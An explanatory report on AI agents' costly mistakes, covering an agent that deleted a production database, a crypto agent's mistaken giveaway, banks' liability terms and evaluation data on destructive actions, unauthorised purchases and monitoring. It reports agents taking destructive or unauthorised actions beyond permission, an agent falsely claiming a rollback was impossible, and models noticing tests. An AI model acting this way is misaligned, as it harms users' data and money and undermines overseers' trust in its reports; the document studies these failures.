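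Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane writes that all of Railway's tokens carry full powers. Abdelwahab replies that some were limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process did not make it obvious which to choose. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live data. But Crane had wanted a token that could only manage domains, and the ones Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, not what it can do there.

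Other customers were less sympathetic. When sungkhum asked about the incident on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply said that anyone who did not leave a live key "in a random file like this guy did" should be fine. Engineers gave this sound advice long before AI agents existed. But a forgotten key used to be dangerous mainly if an intruder found it, and now it is also dangerous if an AI agent finds it while trying to finish a task.

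Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. Of the four causes, only the model's behavior was a new kind of fault. Access tokens with broad permissions, missing confirmations and backups stored beside the original data are old faults with known remedies, but no comparable remedy exists yet for a model that usually follows a rule and occasionally breaks it.

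### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It quoted a rule against guessing, said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and concluded that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane published this as a confession, and many reports led with it.

A language model that receives such a question writes a reply that fits the conversation so far, including the rules, the commands, their results and the user's complaint. It can correctly list which commands broke the rules, as can anyone else who reads the log. It has no record of how it chose those commands, apart from any reasoning it wrote down at the time. "I guessed" may be true, but it is also what an apologetic person would say, and the model might well have written it whatever the real cause was.

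The question encourages an admission, because it comes from an angry customer and assumes that the agent did wrong. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised taking such details "with a grain of salt" because some came from the chatbot. That caution is justified, since Replit's agent falsely said that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin could test that claim, but an agent's statements about its own motives are much harder to test, and there is no reason to think they are more reliable.

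In its confession, the PocketOS agent also overstated how clearly it had broken the rule. The rule it quoted at length forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a disk at a hosting company is not a git command. A sensible employee would have understood that the rule applied all the more to something worse. But the agent may have deleted the disk partly because the rule didn't mention disks. That would be a different failure from ignoring a clear prohibition, and it would need a different remedy. We can't tell from the confession which failure occurred.

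Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because it cannot be an excuse made after the fact. OpenAI found that monitors with access to this reasoning detected problems substantially better than monitors given only the model's actions. But the reasoning is still incomplete evidence. In some of OpenAI's tests, it gave little sign of trouble, and the misleading claim appeared only in the final answer.

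An experiment would be better still. PocketOS could rebuild the staging task on a machine with no real data, give the agent the same faulty credentials and run it several hundred times, then repeat the runs with one thing changed, such as adding the words "or volumes" to the rules. If the agent deleted the volume in 8 of 400 runs under the original rules and in none under the new ones, the wording probably mattered. If it still deleted the volume about 8 times, the wording probably didn't matter, and PocketOS would have to rely on keeping the token out of the agent's reach.

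## Agents that move money: a mistaken transfer and the banks' terms of 2026

Railway could return PocketOS's database because it had kept another copy, but when an agent sends too much money, or sends it to the wrong person, somebody has to get it back from whoever now holds it. The difficulty depends on the kind of payment, and law and contract determine who bears the loss if the money can't be recovered. Several large US banks rewrote their contracts on this point in late 2026. An accident in February of that year had already shown what can happen when no bank is involved.

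### Lobstar Wilde's 52 million tokens

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with its own Twitter account and cryptocurrency wallet. It was built on OpenClaw, the same software that deleted Summer Yue's emails. Its maker put $50,000 in the wallet and told the agent to have fun. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency called Lobstar and gave the agent 5% of the total supply. When people begged for money on Twitter, the agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of Lobstar and sending the tokens to one of these people at a time.

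In February 2026 it sent one of these people every Lobstar token it had. The maker, pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, explains how this happened:

1. OpenClaw keeps what an agent knows mainly in two places. One is the current conversation, which includes everything the agent has done and seen. The other is a set of files on disk, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session.
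2. When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw condenses it, after first prompting the agent to save anything important to the files.
3. Lobstar Wilde's session crashed before this could happen. The conversation contained a tool name longer than 200 characters, and the company supplying the model rejected every request that included it. OpenClaw could not condense the conversation either, because that also required the model.
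4. The maker started a new session. The agent still had the files describing its personality and tools, but it had never recorded its 5% holding in them.
5. The maker told it to catch up by reading the old conversations. It picked up the habit of giving tokens to beggars, but not the size of its own holding.

A stranger then asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of Lobstar without first checking its balance, so it could not subtract the old balance from the new one to find how many tokens it had bought. When it checked afterwards, it found roughly 52 million tokens, treated all of them as the new purchase and sent them. At the price implied by later reports, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens, so the agent sent roughly 1,500 times as many as it had bought.

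ChainCatcher reports another explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52,439,283 because of a problem with decimal places. This fits the facts less well, because the maker says the transfer emptied Lobstar's wallet, and a decimal error would have matched the wallet's balance only by coincidence. At the same price, 52,439 tokens were also worth about $440, well over what the stranger had asked for.

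The loss is hard to measure. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the tokens at $441,788 and reports that the recipient sold part of them for about $40,000. The first figure multiplies the number of tokens by the latest price, but few people were waiting to buy at that price, and a large sale drives it down. The maker had paid nothing for most of the tokens. News of the mistake then attracted buyers, and the agent's wallet received a fee from every trade and ended the day with more than $300,000.

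The maker therefore gained from the publicity, and Edge & Node's *the 450000 lesson no one asked for* acknowledges that the episode may have been a marketing stunt. The blockchain's public record confirms that the transfer happened but not why. Edge & Node, which sells software in this field, argues that the weakness was real either way, because the agent had no limit on the size of a transfer. That seems right, since a limit of $1,000 would have stopped this payment.

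Only the recipient could have returned the tokens. A transfer on a public blockchain is normally final once the network has confirmed it, and no bank holds the account or can reverse the transfer.

### Operator's eggs and reversible payments

OpenAI's Operator made a much smaller mistake in 2025, when it bought a journalist $31 worth of eggs without asking for confirmation. It paid by card, which is among the easier kinds of payment to reverse.

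The law would not clearly treat the purchase as unauthorised. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a cardholder can also dispute a purchase of goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The journalist might have refused the eggs and asked for the money back. The merchant usually bears the loss in such a dispute, so reversing the payment would have moved the loss to the shop, which had sold exactly what Operator ordered.

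Transfers between bank accounts are harder to undo. Under Citi's customer agreement, the receiving bank may pay whoever holds the account number on the instruction, and the transfer may be final even if the name does not match. An agent that gets one digit wrong could therefore send money to a stranger, and the customer would depend on the stranger or the stranger's bank to return it. JPMorgan Chase also warned customers that authorised transactions might not be reversible, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

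Citigroup's $81 trillion error was easy to correct because the money never left its own books. The harm from an agent's mistaken transfer depends on the kind of payment it can use as well as the amount it can send. A user can dispute an agent's mistaken credit card charges, but may be unable to recover the money from even one mistaken cryptocurrency transfer.

### What five banks told their customers

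Banks began restricting outside AI agents soon after Meta released Muse, a personal AI assistant. On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not allow outside agents to act in customers' accounts. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes similar moves by Citi, Wells Fargo and the broker Charles Schwab within a week. PNC and Ally followed.

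| Bank | Outside agents in customers' accounts | Who is responsible for an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, from 24 November | Allowed at the customer's own risk, but the bank may block them | The customer, even if the agent exceeds its authority |
| Citi, November | The agreement cautions against them; Citi says separately that it does not permit them | The customer, even if the agent exceeds its authority |
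| JPMorgan Chase, from 1 January 2027 | No logging in with a customer's credentials | The customer who lets an agent in anyway |
| PNC, from 19 December | No transactions unless PNC specifically permits them | The customer who gives an agent access |
| Ally, email in November | Warns that agents may misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions | The customer who authorises the agent |

The banks differ more about agents' access to accounts than about who pays. Even the banks that forbid agents say what happens if a customer uses one anyway, and in every case the customer is responsible. WPXI's *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting on customer accounts* (2026) and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* report PNC's position, and the EURweb article also reports Ally's.

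Citi (2026) is the most detailed. It treats anything an agent does with a customer's login as authorised, and accepts no duty to investigate even if the agent's actions conflict with the customer's prompts. It makes customers responsible for errors, misinterpretations and actions beyond the agent's authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". If the agent's copy of the password leaks, Citi also treats a stranger's use of it as authorised by the customer.

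Citi's agreement defines an AI agent broadly enough to cover software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" for a customer, which would seem to include an old payment program with no AI in it. But the new section excludes AI tools that Citi provides. So despite the section's title, its scope depends on who supplied the software and whether it acts for the customer, and hardly at all on whether it is AI.

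Wells Fargo has mostly put agents into a category it already had for people. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that the bank may treat an agent's requests as if the customer had made them directly. The bank's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that took effect in May, already did much the same for delegates, the people a customer appoints to use an account. It treated every transaction a delegate made as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", and made the customer solely responsible for supervising delegates.

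Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that Wells Fargo now requires customers to withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep proof of having done so and show it on request. The customer stays responsible until the bank has been told. A spokesperson explained that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see it.

### What Regulation E protects

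Federal law limits what a bank's contract can make a consumer pay. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, cover most electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases and online bill payments. They define an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer initiates without actual authority, and from which the customer receives no benefit.

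If a thief uses a stolen debit card, a customer who reports the theft within two business days of discovering it generally loses no more than $50. A customer who reports it later may lose up to $500, or more if they fail to report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the statement showing them. The bank bears the rest.

A transfer does not count as unauthorised, however, if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access to the account, such as a card or password. This exception lasts until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. It applies even when the person does more than the customer allowed. Someone who lends a friend a debit card for a $50 purchase cannot recover the extra $450 from the bank if the friend spends $500.

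Regulation E also has a procedure for correcting errors, which include unauthorised transfers, transfers of the wrong amount and bookkeeping mistakes by the bank:

1. The customer reports the error within 60 days of the bank sending the statement on which it first appears.
2. The bank investigates within 10 business days. It can usually take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed money to the account in the meantime.
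3. If the bank finds an error, it corrects it within one business day. If it finds none, it explains why and can take back the provisional credit.

The customer does not have to show that the bank was careless. But the problem has to meet the regulation's definition of an error, and an agent's mistake is hard to fit within that definition.

### A $120 bill paid as $1,200

Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to a bank account and asks it to pay a $120 electricity bill. The agent pays $1,200 instead, and the customer reports the mistake the next morning.

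On the usual reading of Regulation E, the payment is authorised because the customer gave the agent the password. The bank also sent the $1,200 it was instructed to send, so it may investigate and still find no error. The $50 cap does not apply, because it covers only unauthorised transfers.

A small change in the facts gives a very different result:

| What happens to the account | What the customer can expect to lose |
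|---|---|
| The agent asks for $120 and the bank sends $1,200 by mistake | Nothing, because the bank must correct its error |
| A thief takes $1,200 with a stolen debit card, and the customer reports it promptly | At most $50 |
| The agent asks for $1,200 | $1,080, unless the electricity company returns it |
| The agent pays $1,200 after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting its instructions | Probably nothing |

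The overpayment in the third row may do little lasting damage. The electricity company would probably refund the extra $1,080 or credit it toward the next nine bills. Until then, the customer is without that money and may face fees if the account runs out. If the agent also gets the account number wrong and pays a stranger, the customer may lose all $1,200 and still owe the electricity company $120.

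A business would have even less protection, because Regulation E covers only consumers. Mondaq explains that a state law, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, governs commercial payment orders and wires. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. Such procedures check who sent an instruction, and Citi's agreement states that its own "is not intended to detect errors in the content of your instructions". The company whose invoice reader paid $12,500 instead of $2,500 would have to ask its supplier to return the extra $10,000.

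### Where lawyers disagree

According to Mondaq, the dispute between customer and bank is largely settled. A customer who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows unless they told the bank that the permission had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. Mondaq expects harder disputes between customers and the companies that provide agents.

Other lawyers are less sure. In *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026), financial services lawyers say that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. National Law Review reports that regulators have indicated the law may need clarifying. Colliander notes that neither regulators nor courts have yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer gave access to.

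The uncertainty comes partly from the word "person". Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it, with an exception for a person whom the customer gave access. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it seems to fit neither the definition nor the exception. If the agent is merely a tool, the customer presumably made the payment. If the company running the agent is the person, the exception applies because the customer gave that company the password. The customer seems to lose either way, although a court could read the rule differently for software whose behaviour the customer could not control.

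The law probably puts the loss from the $1,200 payment on the customer even without the bank's terms, so the terms matter less here than the news coverage suggested. They are more important where they go beyond the law. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers waive their rights under it, so a bank cannot make an unauthorised transfer authorised by calling it that in a contract.

Citi's term on leaked passwords is the most doubtful in this respect. Suppose a criminal breaks into the agent company's servers, copies the customer's password and takes $1,200. The customer gave the password only to the company, so there is a good argument that the transfer was unauthorised and the $50 cap applies. Citi could reply that the customer ignored its warning, but under Regulation E a consumer's carelessness does not raise the cap.

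Wells Fargo's demand for proof may also conflict with the Act, which requires the bank, in a lawsuit over an allegedly unauthorised transfer, to prove that the transfer was authorised. A bank can often do this by showing that the customer shared the password, but it cannot use a contract to shift that burden to the customer. The term has more force when a customer has told only the agent, and not the bank, to stop. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer whom Colliander cites, asks what happens if the customer can prove this but the agent carries on. Under Regulation E, the customer must tell the bank and is probably liable for whatever the agent does before then.

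Wire transfers are also disputed, because banks treat them as outside Regulation E. *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims* (Dryhurst and Mezzino, 2026) describes a case in which a caller posing as bank staff took control of a Bank of America customer's phone and moved $106,000. The bank denied the claims on the ground that the transfers were wires. As the title indicates, the ruling may let more such customers bring claims under the EFTA. It would help victims of fraud more than people whose own agent overpaid a bill.

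### What a bank can see

The banks' best argument is that they cannot know what a customer told an agent. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank receives an ordinary instruction to pay $1,200. It has neither the bill nor the message asking for $120. National Law Review explains that such an agent has the same permissions as the customer, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant makes a related criticism of banks' own systems, saying that many check a user's identity only at login.

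Critics reply that nobody can use an agent the way the banks' terms assume. Kacy Kim, who teaches marketing at Bryant University, points out that consumers approve goals and not every click. Citi expects customers to monitor an agent to make sure its actions are accurate and within its authority. A customer who checked each payment before it went out would catch the extra zero, but would also do much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

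Both sides are right about agents that use a customer's password, which is a good reason to give agents another way to access accounts. A bank could let the customer approve an agent to pay one payee up to $150 a month. It could then refuse a $1,200 payment without reading the customer's messages. Visa already requires something similar of companies whose agents pay by card. According to Mondaq, these companies must register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. The technology investor David Sacks argues in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) that banks should support agents that customers direct, and cites a connection between American Express and Muse that lets users limit and revoke access.

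A limit would not catch every error. If the agent paid $140 instead of $120, the payment would go through, and the bank would still have no way to know it was wrong. But the limit would reduce the possible loss from thousands of dollars to at most $150 a month.

For now, most large banks let outside agents see balances but not move money. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies so that a person authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. This would give customers back the chance to check a payment, which agents remove, though a person who taps "approve" on every payment may stop reading the amounts.

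Banks also have a commercial reason to keep out even agents that make no mistakes, because an agent could move a customer's savings to wherever they earn the most. National Law Review cites average interest of roughly 0.1% on checking accounts, compared with 3.3 to 5% elsewhere. On $10,000, that is $10 a year instead of $330 to $500. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

Evidence of harm was thin when the banks acted, though the safety argument may still be sound. IBTimes UK found that the October reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses. Charles Schwab was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money, and its chief executive said the number was not high. The banks may have acted before losses grew, as their critics would normally want.

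The rule on who bears the losses seems settled now, but it could change if many people lose money to agents' mistakes. Digital Transactions (2026) compares agents with Zelle, a US payment service on which fraudsters persuaded customers to send them money. Those customers had authorised the payments themselves, but public pressure changed assumptions about how much responsibility banks should take.

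### Why a bank corrects its own error but not an agent's

If a customer wants to pay $120 and $1,200 leaves the account, the customer loses the same amount whether the bank or an AI agent made the mistake. But Citi accepts liability only for its own failure to transfer the correct amount, and holds the customer responsible if the agent requested the wrong one.

The most obvious reason is that the bank has less evidence of an agent's mistake. When a bank adds the zero, its records contain an instruction for $120 and a payment of $1,200. Its staff can see the mismatch, and routine reconciliation may reveal it before the customer complains. When an agent adds the zero, the instruction and the payment are both for $1,200. The only evidence of a mistake is in the customer's conversation with the agent, which another company holds. A bank that refunded such payments on the customer's word would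 also invite false claims from people who had asked for $1,200 and later regretted it.

Evidence is only part of the reason, however. When a customer reports a stolen card, the bank may also have trouble telling theft from a false claim, but the law still makes it refund everything above $50. The bank bears that loss even though it didn't cause the theft and can't easily recover the money.

The agent differs from the bank's software and from a thief because the customer chose it. The customer cannot choose the other two and has little control over them. Making the bank pay for the losses they cause gives it a reason to improve its software and look for suspicious payments. But the bank did not select the customer's agent and may have advised against using one. On this reasoning, an agent is like a bookkeeper the customer hired. If the bookkeeper pays the wrong amount, the customer bears the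 loss first and then decides whether to claim it from the bookkeeper.

The comparison is reasonable as far as the bank is concerned, but a bookkeeper can repay the money, lose the job or be sued. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, which points out that an AI system has no legal personhood in the United States and cannot bear liability. The loss has to fall on a user, a developer or some other legal person. To recover the $1,080 from anyone other than the electricity company, a customer would have to claim it from the company that supplied the agent, and Mondaq notes that current law does not resolve that dispute.

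The evidence problem largely disappears when the bank supplies the agent. If a customer asked a Citi agent to pay $120 and it paid $1,200, Citi could hold records of both the request and the payment, and could find the mismatch much as it finds its own posting errors. The customer would also not have used an outside agent against the bank's advice. Both points make it easier to defend Citi's decision to exclude its own tools from the new terms, which could otherwise look like favouring its own products. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* takes the exclusion to mean that customers face no extra liability when those tools go wrong, which is weaker than a promise to refund them.

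## How often agents err and how badly: test results and usage data

Reports of deleted databases and mistaken transfers do not show how often agents make such mistakes, because people seldom report the tasks that went well. Researchers have therefore given agents the same tasks repeatedly, and AI companies have tested their own models and sampled what customers' agents do. Their published error rates range from more than one task in three to fewer than one in a thousand. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they count as an error and how hard they try to provoke one.

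### The same task five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tests don't cover today's best models. The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used 26 τ-bench tasks that others had already checked for mistakes.

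Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in word choice for models that allowed it, but those models' behaviour still varied. One reason is that a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounded total very slightly. That can be enough to change a word in a language model's output, and then every step that follows from it.

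The researchers scored four properties:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result each time, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is.

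The consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and an agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five runs fail, so an agent that never succeeds is perfectly consistent. The score can therefore distinguish an agent that fails the same tasks every time from an equally accurate one whose results vary from run to run.

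Suppose two agents each handle 80% of refund requests correctly. The first always fails on the same 20% of requests, while the second has an 80% chance of handling any request correctly. A company can run a trial to find the requests the first agent fails on and send those to a clerk. This doesn't work for the second agent, which could fail on any request and has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of handling the same one correctly five times in a row.

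All 15 models had fairly inconsistent results, and agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. They usually took the same kinds of action each time but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models find more ways to do the same task. Many models also did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Over two years, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

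Predictability matters because people can limit their checking to the risky steps only if something marks those steps as risky. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Recent models' confidence matches their success rate better than it used to, but an agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks can match perfectly by reporting 80% confidence every time, which doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check. Recent models have generally become better at reporting less confidence in the tasks they got wrong on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest are worse. This is a problem for Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's proposal that agents pause before a doubtful step, at least where the agent itself has to recognise the doubt.

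### Wrong charges and the safety score

For the safety score on τ-bench, an AI model read the full record of each run and looked for breaches of four rules. The agent had to verify the customer's identity, avoid unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, and resist attempts to get round the airline's policy. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common breach across all the models. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most breaches were low or moderate in severity.

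The judge graded each breach as low, medium or high, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a task had several breaches, only the worst counted. The safety score is then:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation)

Two very different agents can get the same score:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 10% | 2.5% |
| Average severity | 0.25 | 1.0 |
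| Safety score | 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975 | 1 − 0.025 × 1.0 = 0.975 |
| Violations in 10,000 tasks | 1,000 minor | 250 serious |

The weights make one serious violation equal to four minor ones, so 1,000 minor violations count the same as 250 serious ones. If a minor violation is a $10 overcharge and a serious one is a $10,000 refund to the wrong person, agent A's 1,000 minor violations cost $10,000 and agent B's 250 serious ones cost $2.5 million. The scale can't reflect that difference because no violation can count for more than 1.

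Rabanser and colleagues attribute the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who actually objected to multiplying probability by damage, largely for this reason. But Rabanser and colleagues also report the two factors separately, so readers can tell agents A and B apart.

The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages only consistency, robustness and predictability. They treat safety as a hard constraint that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores are. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the three averaged properties and causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. Including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85, so the agent would look more reliable even though its rate of catastrophes ought to disqualify it.

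The study is too small to measure rare disasters, with only 130 attempts per model (five runs of 26 tasks). Even if a model had no violations in 130 independent attempts, its true violation rate could be as high as about 2.3%, and five runs of the same task are not really independent. The judge was also a language model, which can make mistakes.

### A million tool calls

Usage data can cover far more cases, and the tasks are mostly ones that customers actually wanted done. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company sampled 998,481 tool calls from the interface through which other businesses' software uses its model Claude. A tool call is a single request to use a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. Claude then classified each call from the conversation around it:

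- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

The last figure, 0.8%, amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and nearly all such emails are presumably fine. The study does not estimate how many of the irreversible actions were mistakes. If a service handled 100 million calls a day, the same share would give 800,000 irreversible actions a day. If only one in 1,000 of those were a mistake, there would be 800 irreversible mistakes a day, though most would probably do little damage.

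The most useful number for the dispute about agents would be the share of actions that were irreversible and had no person involved, but it can't be calculated from the three percentages. If human involvement were unrelated to reversibility, about 2,200 of the 8,000 irreversible actions would have had nobody involved, but the actual number could be anywhere from none to all of them. Human involvement did vary with task complexity, with people involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

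For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not read the conversations, so it relied on Claude to classify them. When its staff checked the method by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but that it sometimes found a person where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the involvement visible in the conversations. But a customer may review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

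Reversibility is even harder to judge from a single call, because it often depends on something outside the conversation. Everyone dealing with the PocketOS deletion had good reason to think it was irreversible until Railway turned out to have another backup. A classifier reading only the deletion request could not have detected that backup.

Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 to 10. Calls that traded cryptocurrency autonomously averaged 2.2, which seems low given that Lobstar Wilde gave away all its tokens. But Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it expects many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security tests. It advises using the scores to compare actions, not as absolute measurements.

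The sample also reflects what agents were doing in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo a file edit and can test the result before anyone relies on it. If agents do more work in finance or customer service, the share of irreversible actions may well rise. Long coding sessions also carry extra weight, because each call had a separate chance of entering the sample.

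The study also covers how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. That probably works when a long task gradually goes wrong. It would not have helped PocketOS, because a single request deleted the volume before anyone could interrupt.

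### Tests for destructive actions

OpenAI began testing for destructive actions because its coding models were more likely to attempt them when they came across changes the user had made during the task. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that even a request to "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run a command that deletes someone's work. OpenAI trained the model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded it for not reverting them. The company then built a test of how often a model preserves such edits and avoids destructive actions.

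OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training and an added prompt that made the agent ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. OpenAI published a second, harder test with GPT-5.5. After a long session in which the agent and a simulated user had both changed files, the agent had to undo only its own changes.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions (first test) | Preserves the user's work (second test) |
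|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – |

In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi welcomed the rise in the first column up to GPT-5.3-Codex but warned that the remaining 12% meant users "can't fully rest easy". The warning is fair, but the 12% figure doesn't measure how often the model destroyed data in ordinary use, because the test deliberately introduces a conflicting edit and most coding sessions contain none.

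The second column is more worrying. GPT-5.3-Codex had the second-best score on the first test but the worst on the second, preserving the user's work only 8% of the time. It had learned not to revert a user's edits during a task, but this helped little when it had to undo a long series of changes and separate its own from the user's. A high score on a test of one kind of destructive behaviour is therefore weak evidence about another kind, even when the two look closely related.

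The drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to interpret. When OpenAI tested the two together in July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, down from 0.90 earlier, and Sol scored 0.83. OpenAI called this "slightly below", but the share of failures rose by about two-fifths, from 12% to 17%. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts telling them to be cautious, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to do without these, so part of the drop may come from the missing prompts. The two models tied at 0.44 on a stricter measure, which counts a run only if the agent leaves the user's data alone and also finishes the task correctly. This excludes runs in which the agent avoids destructive actions by doing nothing.

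None of these scores would have predicted that Codex would delete home folders that month, because the tests measure only whether an agent overwrites or reverts someone's edits.

### Unauthorised purchases and the newest models

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results from a broader set of tests, which put models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. Users get this policy by default.

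| Unwanted outcome | Sol | Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each row for a specific outcome presumably covers only tasks that risked that outcome, since otherwise the rate for transactions could not exceed the rate for all outcomes.

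The confirmation policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, almost as much as replacing Sol with Astra did. Written instructions can prevent most mistakes of a particular kind, even though Crane was right, after the PocketOS deletion, that they cannot force an agent to obey. A company that lets an agent spend money still has to plan for the 4.3% that remained when Astra had the policy, and a spending limit applies to those transactions too.

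These rates also depend on the test. Earlier in the year, OpenAI scored Sol 0.98 for asking the user's permission before financial transactions, which suggests a failure rate of 2%. On the September tasks, with the confirmation policy in place, the failure rate was 7.4%. Neither figure measures how often Sol makes unauthorised purchases for real customers, who do not usually try to confuse it.

Astra's 0.0% for destructive actions needs similar care. If OpenAI had run 500 relevant tasks, for example, a result of zero would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. OpenAI warns, about a related set of tests, that finding no failures does not show that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere. The results may also be out of date, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists later reports on GPT-6.1 Terra and on October updates to other GPT-6 models.

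To get closer to ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents. It removed the final step of each conversation, had Sol and Astra each produce a new one with simulated tools, and had a monitor grade the result on its severity scale. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times at level 3 or above, about once in 740 tasks, and Astra 34 times, about once in 1,600. Both rates are far below those in the workplace tests, mainly because these tasks weren't designed to cause trouble.

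The monitor may miss some serious behaviour, particularly new kinds. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested an earlier monitor on 21 real sessions that people had graded as level 3, and it flagged nearly all of them. When OpenAI removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still detected most of the bad behaviour in that category but graded less than half of it as level 3. Astra may also have behaved better because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test (9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol). However, Astra still behaved better when tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned this were excluded.

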